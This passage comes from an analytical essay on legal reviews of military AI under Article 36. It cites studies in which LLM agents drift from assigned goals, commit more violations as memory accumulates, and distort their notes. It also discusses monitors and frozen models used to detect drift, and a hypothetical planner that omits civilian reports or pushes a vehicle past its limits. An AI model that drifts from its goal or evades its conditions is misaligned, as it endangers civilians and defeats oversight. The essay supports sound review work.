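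The chance of departing may also rise as the mission goes on, which would make short tests misleading. Suppose it climbs steadily from 0.01% at the first step to 0.19% at the thousandth. The average is still 0.1%, and the risk over the whole mission is still about 63%. But engineers who tested only the first 100 steps would see a departure in about 2% of runs. If they assumed a constant rate, they would predict a risk of less than 20% for the full mission.

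Tests therefore need to last as long as the planned missions. By the rule of three, 60 such tests without a departure would support the claim that fewer than 5% of missions contain one.

### When initiative and error look the same

To count departures, a reviewer has to recognize them, which is harder in war than in a simulated fund with two opposed goals. Suppose a commander orders an agent to help stop supplies from reaching a town, and the agent moves a surveillance drone from a bridge to a road farther north. The agent may have read a new report that the supply convoy has changed its route, or it may have misread the order and begun looking for as many trucks as possible, wherever they are going. The commander can't tell which from the drone's movement alone.

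Richard and colleagues describe the same problem in a system that reorders priorities across several levels of command. The system's output can be identical whether it changed priorities because of new intelligence or because it misread the commander's intent. Each change also alters the tasks of the units below, so a mistake can spread before anyone questions it.

If the agent logged every report it read, an investigator could check whether any was about the convoy and whether it justified the move. But Richard and colleagues caution that a log can record which items an agent used without establishing which of them changed its behavior. The commander could also ask the agent what its goal is. In Arike and colleagues' test, the goals that models stated at the end largely matched their measured drift, but an agent that had misunderstood an order could sincerely repeat the misunderstanding.

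Researchers do not agree on what drift is. Arike and colleagues measured it by comparison with a run without pressure. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal, as when an agent assigned to check answers rejects correct ones. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates "commitment drift", in which the goal disappears from the material the agent is working with, from "binding drift", in which the goal is still there but the agent loses track of which object it concerns. An agent with commitment drift might stop watching the bridge, while one with binding drift might watch the wrong bridge. The two need different repairs, and a reviewer could not tell from a single drift score which had occurred.

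Some departures from an assigned goal may be improvements. Menon and colleagues also ran a simulated emergency room in which agents had to put insured patients first but were pressured to put the sickest first. They counted an agent that gave in as drifting, though many people would prefer its choice.

Richard and colleagues conclude that military testing has no general criterion for goal drift, and that the measures researchers have proposed are still early and unstandardized. But a legal reviewer may not need one. For a particular mission, the reviewer can ask whether the system stayed within the target types, area and period that the commander considered. This test would catch the drone that moves on to vehicles in the next valley, but not a planning agent that stays within all its limits and gives the commander poor advice.

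### Changes through stored memory

Many AI agents keep notes in a memory that carries over from one task to the next. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how this memory changes behavior when nobody is attacking the system. They let agents build up memory from routine work and saved copies of it at intervals. They then gave the same test requests to agents using each copy and to the same model with no memory. Agents with memory committed more violations, such as leaking private information, and the rate tended to rise as the memory grew.

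Simply counting violations over time would have been misleading. When the researchers had an agent process one Enron employee's emails from 2000 and 2001, violations also accumulated for a version without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. Similarly, an army that recorded more targeting errors in a month of heavy fighting could not tell from the count alone whether the system had changed or the cases had become harder.

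Even irrelevant notes can affect an AI agent's important decisions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents notes about a user's personal habits before professional tasks. For example, an agent given a note that the user skims novels might choose a quick check over a thorough one before merging a large product catalog. Across eight models, such notes shifted between 38% and 83% of the critical settings in a harmful direction, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral notes. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. Reviewers still have reason to test whether a note that the commander hates waiting makes a planning agent verify targets less carefully.

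Agents can also distort their notes when they rewrite them. In an example from *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a note that a woman planned to build an academy became a note that she was already building it. When the researchers replaced a correct note with a distorted one, later failures rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in the three models they tested. In a targeting system, a report that the enemy might move into a school could become a statement that the enemy is there, which would make the school look like a military objective.

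Richard and colleagues describe how such an error could pass from one shift to the next. Their example is a system that maintains a picture of the battlefield for successive watch officers. It passes on its inferences and observations without marking which is which. Wiping its memory would bring it closer to the version engineers tested, but would remove the continuity that makes it useful. Since nobody has changed the software, current practice would not require new tests.

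### What makes a weapon "new"?

Whether these changes require another legal review depends on what "new" means in Article 36. Buchan argues that an existing weapon becomes new when it undergoes a material change. Software that passively defends a state's networks needs another review if the state modifies it to pursue attackers into their own networks, but an AI-enabled drone does not need one if it is made smaller and lighter to save fuel. Buchan would also require a new review if the state's legal obligations changed, even if the weapon stayed the same. But he rejects the view that AI weapons need continuous review throughout their lives.

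Australia's guide, as quoted by Buchan, goes further and extends the review of autonomous weapons across their life cycle, "from its inception, through acquisition and during its in-service use". Buchan cites Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders in support of this approach.

The wording of Article 36 supports Buchan's position, because it lists study, development, acquisition and adoption but not service. The article's purpose supports Australia's position, because a review is meant to prevent unlawful use, and an approval based on behavior that has since changed may no longer do so. The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to, because a state can apply Buchan's test only if it knows that a material change has occurred. Engineers know when they have changed a drone's weight, but they have to keep measuring learned behavior to find out whether it has changed. Buchan's position therefore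 still requires continuous technical checks, even though it does not require continuous legal review.

Goal drift within one mission doesn't make a weapon new, since nobody has modified it. The original review has to cover the risk of drift, because long missions are part of the weapon's expected use.

A new model version is clearly a modification, but whether it is material depends on how the system's behavior changes. Li and colleagues compared newer and older models in nine product families. The newer model broke the rules more often in four and less often in five. Only two changes in these rates were clearly larger than sampling error, and both were increases, from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 and from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. A reviewer should not assume that an update is safer, or that the old test results still apply, until engineers have repeated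 the tests.

Memory is the hardest case to classify. If an engineer rewrote an agent's instructions so that it checked targets less carefully, Buchan would presumably call the change material. Notes that accumulate in the agent's memory during routine work could have the same effect, and his test does not require that a person make the change. On this reading, an agent could become a new means of warfare without anyone deciding to change it.

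### Weapons that keep learning

Future weapons might continue their training in the field, which would change the model itself and not only its notes. The ICRC would require another review if this altered how a weapon selects or engages targets. Some learning would not, such as when a gun learns to aim ahead of a moving vehicle and so gets better at the task the reviewer approved. But if the gun learns to fire when vehicles slow down near a market because it hits more of them there, the risk to civilians has changed, and a lawyer needs to examine the weapon again.

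Repeated reviews in the field come too late to prevent an unlawful attack if lawyers examine a learned behavior only after the weapon has used it in combat. Each review would therefore have to cover the weapon's current behavior and anything it could plausibly learn before the next review. Engineers could make this manageable by limiting what the weapon can learn, for example by letting it improve its aim but not change which objects it treats as targets. In a large fleet, each drone may also learn different things from its own experience, and tests of one would then be weak evidence about the others.

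Lawyers already deal with frequent changes in cyber weapons, which engineers often build for a single target and then modify repeatedly. Vestner and Borgesano, writing for the Lieber Institute, suggest applying the same methods to AI. They take their standard from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. It calls for another review after "significant changes" but not after "minor changes" that leave the operational effects the same. They acknowledge that the line between the two is hard to draw. They also recommend considering Germany's practice of reviewing cyber tools alongside operational planning, which allows lawyers to respond quickly.

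This model suits declared updates to AI systems. It is less suited to changes that come from a system's memory, because a programmer who modifies a cyber tool knows about the change, while memory may alter a system's behavior without anyone knowing. Moving reviews closer to operations would also mean relying on commanders and their legal advisers, and Buchan doubts that they will always have the technical knowledge, or access to the right experts, to review AI on the battlefield.

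### Freezing, triggers, expiry and monitoring

A state can try to prevent the approved behavior from changing, or try to detect changes. The table compares four remedies.

| Remedy | What it prevents or catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing the model | Updates and training in the field | Drift within a mission, and changes through memory | Delays repairs and improvements |
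| Triggers for re-review | Listed changes and measured shifts in behavior | Changes that nobody listed or measured | False alarms and extra reviews |
| Approvals that expire | Slow or unnoticed changes, at the next round of tests | Failures before the expiry date | Repeated tests of systems that may not have changed |
| Monitoring in service | Some drift and memory effects as they occur | Failures the monitor cannot recognize | Staff time, logging and false alarms |

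Freezing is the easiest remedy to verify, because engineers can compare the installed model with the approved one. To restore the approved behavior, they may also need to restore the system's memory. In an experiment reported in *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers changed an agent's description of itself, let it accumulate 50 memories, and then reversed the change. The agent did not return to its earlier behavior. The remaining memories may have caused this, but the researchers acknowledge that any change to the text a model receives can alter its answers.

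Richard and colleagues describe a less restrictive method. Engineers keep a frozen copy of the approved system and periodically give it some of the same inputs as the fielded system. If their outputs begin to differ, the fielded system has changed. The comparison does not show which output is right, since the fielded system may have learned something useful.

A new model version, data source or region of operations can trigger another review. Richard and colleagues also cite change control plans for medical devices, in which a regulator approves a limited range of modifications in advance. Under a similar plan, a weapons reviewer could allow new map data without another review but require one for a new type of target.

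A trigger based on behavior needs a threshold. Suppose a targeting program misidentified 1% of images when the reviewer approved it. Engineers now test it on 300 fresh images every week and call the lawyers if it gets seven or more wrong. If nothing has changed, the test will raise a false alarm in about 3% of weeks, or roughly twice a year. If the error rate has tripled to 3%, the test will detect the change in about four weeks out of five. If the rate has risen by only half, to 1.5%, the test will detect it in about one week in six. A lower threshold would catch more real changes but send more false alarms to a small legal staff. Richard and colleagues regard choosing these thresholds as a main unresolved problem.

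An approval that expires gives the state a reason to retest even when nobody has noticed a change. It could expire after a certain number of tasks instead of on a set date, since Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that violations tended to rise as memory accumulated. Engineers could rerun the original tests on the agent with a copy of its current memory and, for comparison, with no memory. This would be cheap for a planning agent, whose memory they can copy, but much more expensive for a weapon that needs live trials.

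Monitoring is the only remedy of the four that can catch drift during a mission. Most existing monitoring tracks the data entering a system more than what an agent does, according to Richard and colleagues. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the memories an agent has retrieved before it answers. It caught 97.0% and 98.4% of the violations in two sets of new requests. Those figures do not include false alarms, which would interrupt staff needlessly.

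A monitor also needs a fixed standard. Richard and colleagues warn that monitors that keep updating their baseline for normal behavior can miss a slow decline. If an agent checked slightly fewer sources each week, such a monitor might treat every week as normal. After an alarm, engineers still have to find the cause. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that existing detectors do not measure how an agent's actions would change if a particular memory were neutralized. Without that measurement, engineers might delete a suspicious note that had no effect and leave the harmful one in place.

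Monitoring works best for software that proposes actions, because a person can pause it before anyone acts on its proposals. Monitoring is much weaker for a drone that has lost its radio link. Nobody can correct the drone's drift remotely, so the reviewer has to rely on the time limit and geographic boundary that engineers set before launch.

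## Can reviewers obtain the evidence and understand it?

Tests help reviewers only if they can get the results and interpret them. A state can buy a few hundred artillery shells and fire them on its own range. But much of the evidence about a trained model stays with the company that built it, and a ministry that uses the model as a hosted service may not have a copy to examine.

### Who holds the evidence

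A review of behavioral dispositions would need at least five kinds of evidence. The table shows who normally holds each when a state buys the system from a company.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the training data | Which settings, objects and instructions the system learned from | The model's developer |
| Test logs | What testers tried, with which settings, and every result | The developer for tests before the sale; the ministry for its own trials |
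| Known failures | Where to look for further mistakes | The developer, and military units that have used the system |
| Version history | Whether old test results still apply | The developer for the model; the armed forces or a contractor for local instructions and stored memory |
| Access to run new tests | How the system behaves in the state's own expected uses | Whoever runs the model: the armed forces, or the supplier if it hosts the model |

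A description of the training data helps testers choose test cases. If the training images for a drone that hunts missile launchers included no fuel tankers, testers know to add them to the tests.

The logs need to cover every test, not only the successful ones. A system that errs 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. If a supplier runs ten separate sets of 300 trials, the chance that at least one set is error-free rises to about 40%. A reviewer who saw only that set would wrongly conclude that the error rate was probably below 1%.

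New tests can make up for some missing records. The US Department of War, for example, evaluates new versions of Claude without Anthropic's supervision, even though the two are in a legal dispute. But if a model starts refusing more requests, a tester can't tell from the refusals alone whether the supplier changed the model or someone changed its instructions.

### Contractual and proprietary barriers

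Goussac and Liivoja noted in an August 2025 article for the Lieber Institute that a company that designs a weapon may have "extensive amounts of performance data" that a legal review could use. They found barriers to sharing this information, including contractual and proprietary issues, but don't describe particular cases or estimate how often reviewers fail to get data. A proprietary barrier could arise if a company treats its training data as a trade secret. A ministry might also have a contract that lets it use the software but not see its test logs, or the supplier might have promised another customer to keep failure reports confidential.

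A state has the most leverage over a supplier before it signs the contract. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin of SIPRI, 2026) advises states to specify in the contract what the supplier must deliver and prove. The contract can also require the supplier to share documents needed for the legal review, and provide for further assessments as the system changes. For a planning agent, a ministry could ask for the logs of all tests, notice before each update, and permission to run test orders that the supplier has not seen. A small country that wants a popular commercial model will probably find it harder to get such terms than the Pentagon would.

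Published measures only partly ensure that reviewers can obtain and understand the evidence. In 2022, a Pentagon strategy called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring, and remedies when forces cannot use a system in line with the department's ethical principles. A January 2026 memorandum directed the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Goussac and Boulanin say it remains unclear how the earlier guidance would work on shortened schedules.

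In November 2025, Britain launched a pilot of AI Model Arena, a platform that evaluates models against the defense ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. It could give the ministry results that do not depend on the supplier's tests, but the listed benchmarks do not include compliance with IHL.

Goussac and Boulanin studied procurement in Ukraine, the United States and Britain. They identify no rule in any of the three countries that entitles legal reviewers to models or test data kept by a supplier. British reviewers have a right to all relevant documents, but this right is of little use if the ministry never obtained them.

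### The UK Ministry of Defence and its suppliers

Britain also has a mismatch of expertise, according to *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026). Companies have most of the technical knowledge, while the government has the legal knowledge and the authority to decide what its obligations require. This was easier to manage when the Ministry of Defence specified a weapon and paid a contractor to develop it, because lawyers reviewed the project when the ministry first committed money. AI companies now often develop products with private investment and offer them for sale when nearly finished. Article 36 does not apply to a company that works independently of the state, so the first legal review may come after the main design decisions.

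If lawyers then find a problem, the ministry must pay for a redesign, restrict the system's use, or abandon it. Sari and Evans expect that the more urgently the ministry needs the system, the stronger the calls to cut legal corners will be.

Some systems may never reach the reviewers. Sari and Evans argue that software that merely informs a commander's decision is not a weapon, means or method of warfare. Their reading is narrower than Buchan's and is hard to reconcile with the ministry's 2016 list, which includes software for processing target data.

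The ministry's guidance gives companies little help with the law. The section on legal and ethical questions in JSP 936, the ministry's directive on dependable AI, has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics but only three on law. The directive tells developers to get their own legal advice, but most British AI companies are small, and many have no in-house lawyers. Even a company with excellent lawyers couldn't decide on the ministry's behalf how certain targeting software must be. Sari and Evans point out that there is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98.

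They recommend that the ministry decide what the law requires for particular uses, turn this into performance requirements, and explain them to companies early. They would center this work on the legal team that conducts Article 36 reviews. That team has no mandate to engage with industry generally, including start-ups, and is already stretched, so it would need more resources.

This plan could also improve the evidence, because companies that know the requirements in advance can run and record the right tests. One risk is that the lawyers who advised on a design would later have to judge it. The ministry could reduce that risk by assigning different people to the two tasks.

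### Why a buyer needs its own review

The ICRC's guide says that a state buying a weapon "cannot simply rely" on the seller's view of its legality or on another state's evaluation. The seller has an interest in a favorable finding. Buchan quotes a warning from McClelland, the former British reviewer, that outside parties "may well make impressive assertions concerning accuracy, effects, or even legality". Another government may have less reason to exaggerate, but different treaties may bind it. The buyer may also combine the weapon with equipment or tactics that nobody considered in the earlier review.

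Differences in use matter especially for learned behavior. A drone that recognizes tanks well in the seller's climate and terrain may do badly in the buyer's, and a language model that reliably flags hospitals in English reports might miss them in Arabic ones.

The ICRC's rule does not prevent a buyer from using someone else's evidence. A buyer could accept the seller's full logs, repeat a sample of the tests, and add new ones for its own conditions. It would still have to reach its own legal conclusion. Britain, for example, reviews equipment itself even when another country has already reviewed it and its forces use it.

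Checking a seller's claims takes technical staff. Goussac and Boulanin say states need either their own experts or trusted outside evaluators. Sharing raw test data would help small states most, since few could afford to repeat thousands of trials.

### What reviewers need to know

Article 36 does not specify who must conduct a review. Buchan writes that a standing committee, a temporary group, a single official or even a commander in the field, probably with a legal adviser, may do it. The reviewer needs to know more than IHL. For instance, if European forces plan to use AI for mass surveillance of a city, the reviewer may have to consider an eight-part test from the European Court of Human Rights.

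Opinions differ on how much technical knowledge reviewers need. In a 2017 SIPRI report that Buchan quotes, Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen wrote that reviewers "must have a good grasp of computer science, robotics, biotechnology and neuroscience". Few lawyers could meet that standard. Buchan thinks reviewers don't have to be technology experts, but must understand a weapon well enough to follow its training process, test results and computer modeling. They can consult specialists, including the company's own staff.

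Buchan's standard is more realistic, and a lawyer could meet it without being able to write software. The lawyer would need to know, for example, that 300 trials may be only 30 scenarios run ten times each, and that a test of last year's model may not apply to this year's. The lawyer would find it harder to judge whether the answers to questions about these points are right. If every available expert works for the supplier or for the office that wants to buy the system, the lawyer has no independent way to check.

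### Less time for each review

Palantir and Anduril, two American defense technology companies, told a British parliamentary committee that AI product timelines are measured in weeks or months. Governments are trying to buy faster in response. Britain's 2024 procurement model limits equipment programs to five years and digital programs to three. By default, its armed forces now field a basic version quickly and improve it afterward. The Pentagon's Replicator program, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months.

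Ukraine has gone further by letting military units buy directly from an online catalog of more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones, through a state-run program called Brave1. The program reportedly requires a legal and ethical review, but few details of the review are public.

Faster procurement leaves less time for review before the first approval and creates more versions to check afterward. If testing and legal advice take six weeks and the supplier updates its model every four, a newer version will have replaced the one under review before each review ends. Goussac and Liivoja therefore urge states to plan where legal reviews fit in these faster processes.

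Delaying a weapon for review can also do harm. Goussac and Boulanin note that an enemy can develop countermeasures to a new AI system within months, which erases its advantage. Ukraine turned to cheap drones because it was short of tanks and artillery, and it uses AI partly because Russian jamming disrupts remotely controlled drones. A review that kept a more accurate weapon out of service could increase civilian harm if forces used a less accurate one in the meantime. These are good reasons to start reviews earlier and staff them better, but they don't make an untested system more predictable.

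### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The United States has reduced its independent testing staff while trying to field weapons faster. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after a series of failures, to assess new weapons independently, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* by POGO, a group that monitors the US government. On May 28, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by more than half. He said it performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

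The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), and POGO reported that the office removed 99 programs from its oversight list. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded research center that gave the office technical help, also received notice that all its work for the office would end, according to a letter to the institute's staff that CBS News obtained.

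In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. It also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. According to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026), the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 active programs in one of the Pentagon's rapid procurement channels as of February 2026.

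DOT&E does not conduct legal reviews, and the armed services have their own test organizations, so lawyers can still get test results. But they are less likely to have an independent opinion on whether the tests were good enough. None of these accounts shows that a particular legal review has suffered. In an August letter, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the Pentagon had not provided any analysis to justify the reorganization.

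Involving testers earlier could save time without reducing scrutiny. In a separate report, GAO recommended that the Pentagon require testers to help plan purchases and to test systems repeatedly during development. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

### Secrecy and what outsiders can check

States have good reasons to keep the results of reviews secret. Published results could show an enemy how to defeat a weapon, and published test orders could let suppliers train their models to pass. Lawyers may also write more frankly about a weapon's faults if they know their advice will stay confidential.

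Secrecy also has drawbacks. Buchan writes that it can lead to reviews of uneven rigor and to doubts about whether states conduct them properly, or at all. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon ended these reports in August 2026. This increased such doubts in the United States about testing, if not about legal reviews. The Pentagon said that cuts to the test office would save money, while critics warned of costly mistakes.

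Goussac and Liivoja favor a common compromise in which states publish their methods but not their results. France has recommended that states exchange information on their procedures and define best practices together. For learned behavior, a government could publish the kinds of evidence it requires, the technical qualifications of its reviewers, and the changes that lead to another review, none of which would reveal a weapon's weaknesses.

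If everything is secret, outsiders can judge a review only from how forces later use the weapon. If only the methods are public, outsiders can check whether reviewers are supposed to ask about refusals or long missions, but not whether they did so or how the system performed. Researchers can test the public version of a commercial model, but the military version may have different safeguards and instructions.

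No international body can fill this gap. During the drafting of the Protocol, some states proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but the proposal lacked wide support, and Article 36 left the task to each state. States have not agreed on any system for verifying one another's military AI.

National auditors could do part of the job. GAO reported publicly that the Pentagon's test office lacked staff and expertise, without disclosing how individual weapons performed. An auditor with similar access to a legal review office could report how many AI systems the lawyers had examined, and for how many they had received the supplier's complete test logs.

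## What can reviewers do when the evidence is incomplete, and is it enough?

A reviewer can approve a system, approve it with conditions, send it back for redesign or more tests, or reject it. Article 36 does not specify which option to choose when the evidence is inconclusive. But it requires a state to "determine" whether the law would prohibit the weapon's use, so a state that cannot yet tell has not finished its review.

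Buchan says technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, he suggests strict conditions, such as using the system only for defense, only in stable and predictable surroundings, or only under direct human control. If those conditions are technically impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may conclude that forces cannot use the system lawfully at all.

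### How conditions work

Reviewers can set a condition that limits the circumstances of a system's use, instead of relying on a claim about its disposition. For example, nobody can test a drone everywhere to confirm that it does not mistake civilian trucks for missile launchers. Reviewers can instead require forces to fly it only over a desert range closed to civilian traffic, a rule that a commander can check on a map. The drone may still tend to mistake trucks for launchers, but it will encounter very few trucks there.

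Reviewers already approve older weapons with conditions on their use. Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders, quoted by Buchan, write that reviewers may recommend against firing a mortar at targets close to civilians unless the military advantage outweighs the risk. Buchan would let an autonomous incendiary weapon attack structures and vehicles only when nobody is in them. Australia's guide has a standard formula for such results, which states that use of the weapon is "generally lawful" and then lists "employment considerations".

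Conditions can be instructions to people or can be built into the equipment. The legal scholar Marco Sassòli, whom Buchan also quotes, writes of "construction changes that make certain uses impossible". For example, a speed governor on a vehicle enforces a limit that the crew would otherwise have to remember from a manual. Built-in conditions are usually safer for software that acts faster than its operators can.

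Conditions can fail if they limit something that has little to do with the system's mistakes, or if users do not notice when they have left the approved circumstances.

### One review from start to finish

One example is Buchan's armed ground vehicle, which selects its own targets and distinguishes civilians from combatants well only at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather. The rest of this example, including all the figures, is invented.

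An army wants the vehicle to guard the fenced land around an airfield and patrol a nearby town. It also wants a language model to plan the missions. The model would read intelligence reports and draft each vehicle's route, speed and schedule for an officer to approve. The army hopes the model would later propose targets too.

**Scope.** The vehicle is a weapon, and the planner is at least arguably a means of warfare, because it processes information that helps determine where the vehicle fires. If the planner sent its plans straight to the vehicle, the two might form a single autonomous weapon under the December 2025 draft definition from the GGE on LAWS, which covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components.

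No treaty bans the vehicle or its ammunition. The main legal question is whether its users can direct it at combatants, which depends on what its software recognizes.

Engineers tested the vehicle in 600 different scenarios with civilians at low speed, on firm ground and in clear daylight. It never selected a civilian, so by the rule of three its error rate in those conditions is probably below 0.5%. In 100 scenarios at high speed, on rough ground and in rain, it selected civilians 12 times. Nobody tested it at night. The engineers also changed speed, ground and weather together, so they don't know which caused the errors. Until they test each separately, the reviewer has to limit all three.

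Even in good conditions, the result depends on where the army uses the vehicle. In the town, it might meet 400 civilians a day. With an error rate of 0.5%, it would wrongly select two of them every day. Inside the fence, it might meet two trespassers a month, and the same error rate would mean one wrong selection in about eight years. The fence reduces the number of chances to make a mistake, though the software is no better at recognizing civilians. The engineers would still need to check that the tests included people who behave as trespassers do, for example by running or crawling.

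The weather limit is harder to enforce because rain can start during a patrol. If one in 20 of the vehicle's encounters with civilians happened in conditions as bad as those in the second set of tests, those encounters alone would add 0.6 percentage points to its average error rate, which is more than the upper limit for all its use in good conditions. The reviewer should therefore require a rain sensor that makes the vehicle stop and hold its fire, instead of relying on an operator to notice the weather.

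The tests did not include surrendering or wounded soldiers, whom the law also protects. The reviewer can cover this gap by requiring an operator to confirm the target before the vehicle fires at any person. If jamming cuts the radio link, the vehicle must hold its fire.

These conditions reduce the vehicle's military value. An enemy who learns that the vehicle stops in the rain will attack in the rain, so the airfield still needs human guards. The conditions also do not remove the risk of deception. Buchan notes that an enemy can alter a school bus's appearance so that software misclassifies it as a military transport.

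Engineers gave the planner 300 tasks that each included a report of civilians near the route. It ignored the report in nine (3%). When it had worked a full shift and carried over its notes, it ignored the report in 10% of tasks. The errors were more common when the report came late in a long file or when the order included a deadline, and were unrelated to terrain or weather.

Limits on place and target are therefore less useful for the planner. Keeping it to airfield missions limits where its mistakes can do harm, but it can still make the same mistakes there. For example, it might overlook a message that contractors will be repairing the fence on Tuesday, and send a vehicle there that day. A commander can see rain or a boundary, but probably won't notice that the crucial report was on page 40. Similarly, if the planner may propose only military vehicles as targets, software can check the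 type of target named in a plan, but not whether the planner left out a fact that would have changed the officer's mind.

The planner could also undermine the conditions on the vehicle, for example by sending it quickly across rough ground to meet a deadline. The limits therefore have to be in the vehicle's own software, where the planner can't change them.

Conditions on the planner are more useful if they restrict its role and give the officer another source of information. The reviewer could let it draft routes and schedules but not propose targets. Engineers would keep the tested version in place and clear its notes after every shift. If the planner declined a task, it would have to alert the staff, who would then plan the mission themselves. A separate program would search the reports for any mention of civilians near the route and show the officer the original reports beside the plan.

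The last condition works only if officers read the reports. If one report a day matters, a planner with a 3% error rate will miss one about once a month. If the separate search and the officer together catch 90% of those omissions, one will get through about every 11 months. If officers read the reports only half the time, one will get through about every two months. The reviewer should therefore ask for tests with real officers under realistic time pressure.

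**Decision.** The reviewer can reach a different result for each use.

| System and use | Result | Main conditions or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle inside the fence, by day and in good weather | Approve with conditions | Built-in limits on speed and area; holds fire in rain; operator confirms before it fires at a person |
| Vehicle inside the fence at night | Send back | Test at night |
| Vehicle in the town | Reject for this use | Reconsider only with much stronger evidence or a different design |
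| Planner for airfield routes and schedules | Approve with conditions | Fixed version; notes cleared each shift; officer sees original reports |
| Planner for proposing targets | Send back | Test whether it omits or misreads evidence about civilians |

After approval, the commander and her legal adviser receive the conditions and the reasons for them. Participants at the 2023 Sydney meeting, whom Buchan quotes, said this would help users tell when a weapon needs another review and when ordinary legal advice is enough. Her adviser can deal with a change such as starting patrols an hour later but still in daylight, but the reviewer has to reassess the vehicle if she wants to send it onto the public road outside the fence. The approval could also expire on a set date.

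### Are adapted reviews enough?

Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders defend weapons reviews as useful for autonomous weapons, as do states such as Australia and the United States. They argue that states can apply existing law to these weapons by adapting how they review them. In 2022, Australia and the United States joined Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea in proposing principles and good practices to the GGE. The critics include campaign groups, some AI researchers and the ICRC, which supports reviews but also wants new treaty rules.

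One objection is that researchers know of only about twenty states that conduct reviews. Defenders can reply that shared good practices make it easier for other states to start, and that a new treaty would not by itself give a government trained reviewers. The point about the treaty is fair, but most parties to the Protocol still do not seem to conduct reviews, even though it has required them to for almost fifty years, and voluntary guidance may not do much better.

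Critics also object that the state judges its own weapons. A defense ministry that has spent years developing a drone has an interest in approving it. But according to Buchan, a rigorous review protects the state from responsibility for violations and its soldiers from prosecution. That gives governments a reason to take reviews seriously, though a weaker one if they expect nobody to investigate their attacks. States also judge for themselves whether most of their attacks are lawful, so self-assessment is not unique to weapons reviews. An international inspector would be more independent, but few governments would show it their best weapons.

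Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether reviews are consistent. The defenders' usual answer is to share methods but not results. That would help if one country tests for refusals and another has never thought to, but not if both run the same tests and one accepts an error rate of 0.5% while the other insists on 0.05%. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper from June 2026, argues that binding rules would promote shared standards and save developers from costly redesigns. These benefits are more likely to come from a clear rule, such as a ban on targeting people, than from a general requirement of predictability.

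The hardest objection is that a review cannot make an unpredictable system predictable. Defenders claim only that a reviewer can restrict such a system, or reject it if no restriction would make it safe enough. The airfield vehicle shows how this can work, but the reviewer has to know that the system is unpredictable, and a good test record can hide this. AI researchers Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that regulation has to be based on the technical behavior of models, and that researchers should help write it. Their criticism applies to treaties as much as to reviews. Buchan, who generally favors reviews, accepts that even close work with experts may not be enough to clear some modern AI systems.

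Reviews also leave out some of the harm that concerns the ICRC, because a reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use by one state's forces. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC warns that armed groups and criminals may acquire autonomous weapons that target people, and that police may use them outside war. A flawless review of the airfield vehicle would not stop someone from stealing it or copying its software. Defenders of reviews could reasonably say that export controls and human rights law should deal with these risks, but that would mean reviews alone are not enough.

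### The ICRC's proposed ban

The ICRC proposes to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapons, those that are unpredictable and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions would cover the types of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use the weapon. The ICRC would also make human supervision a treaty requirement.

JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes an unpredictable weapon as one whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force, whether the unpredictability comes from the weapon's design or arises during use. The ICRC's own wording is more demanding, as it recommends banning weapons designed so that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects.

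This ban would depend heavily on national reviews, because somebody has to decide whether people can "sufficiently" understand a particular weapon. Other governments would rarely have access to its software or test results, so the state that owns it would normally decide. The ICRC identifies the legal review as one of the moments when a system's opacity may prevent people from understanding it. If a party to the Protocol also joined the new treaty, Article 36 would require its reviewers to apply the ban.

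Earlier weapons bans were easier to apply. An inspector can usually tell by examining a landmine whether a person's footstep would set it off. Predictability is harder to see and depends on the setting. The same armed vehicle may be predictable on a fenced airfield by day and unpredictable in a crowded street during a storm. A reviewer applying the new ban would need much the same evidence as under the existing rule against indiscriminate weapons.

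The ban would still make it harder to approve a weapon on its test results alone, and other governments could ask a state how it had applied the rule. It could also bind countries outside the Protocol, such as India, Israel and the United States, if they signed it. But a state with no reviewers, or with reviewers who approve whatever the ministry wants, could sign the ban and change very little.

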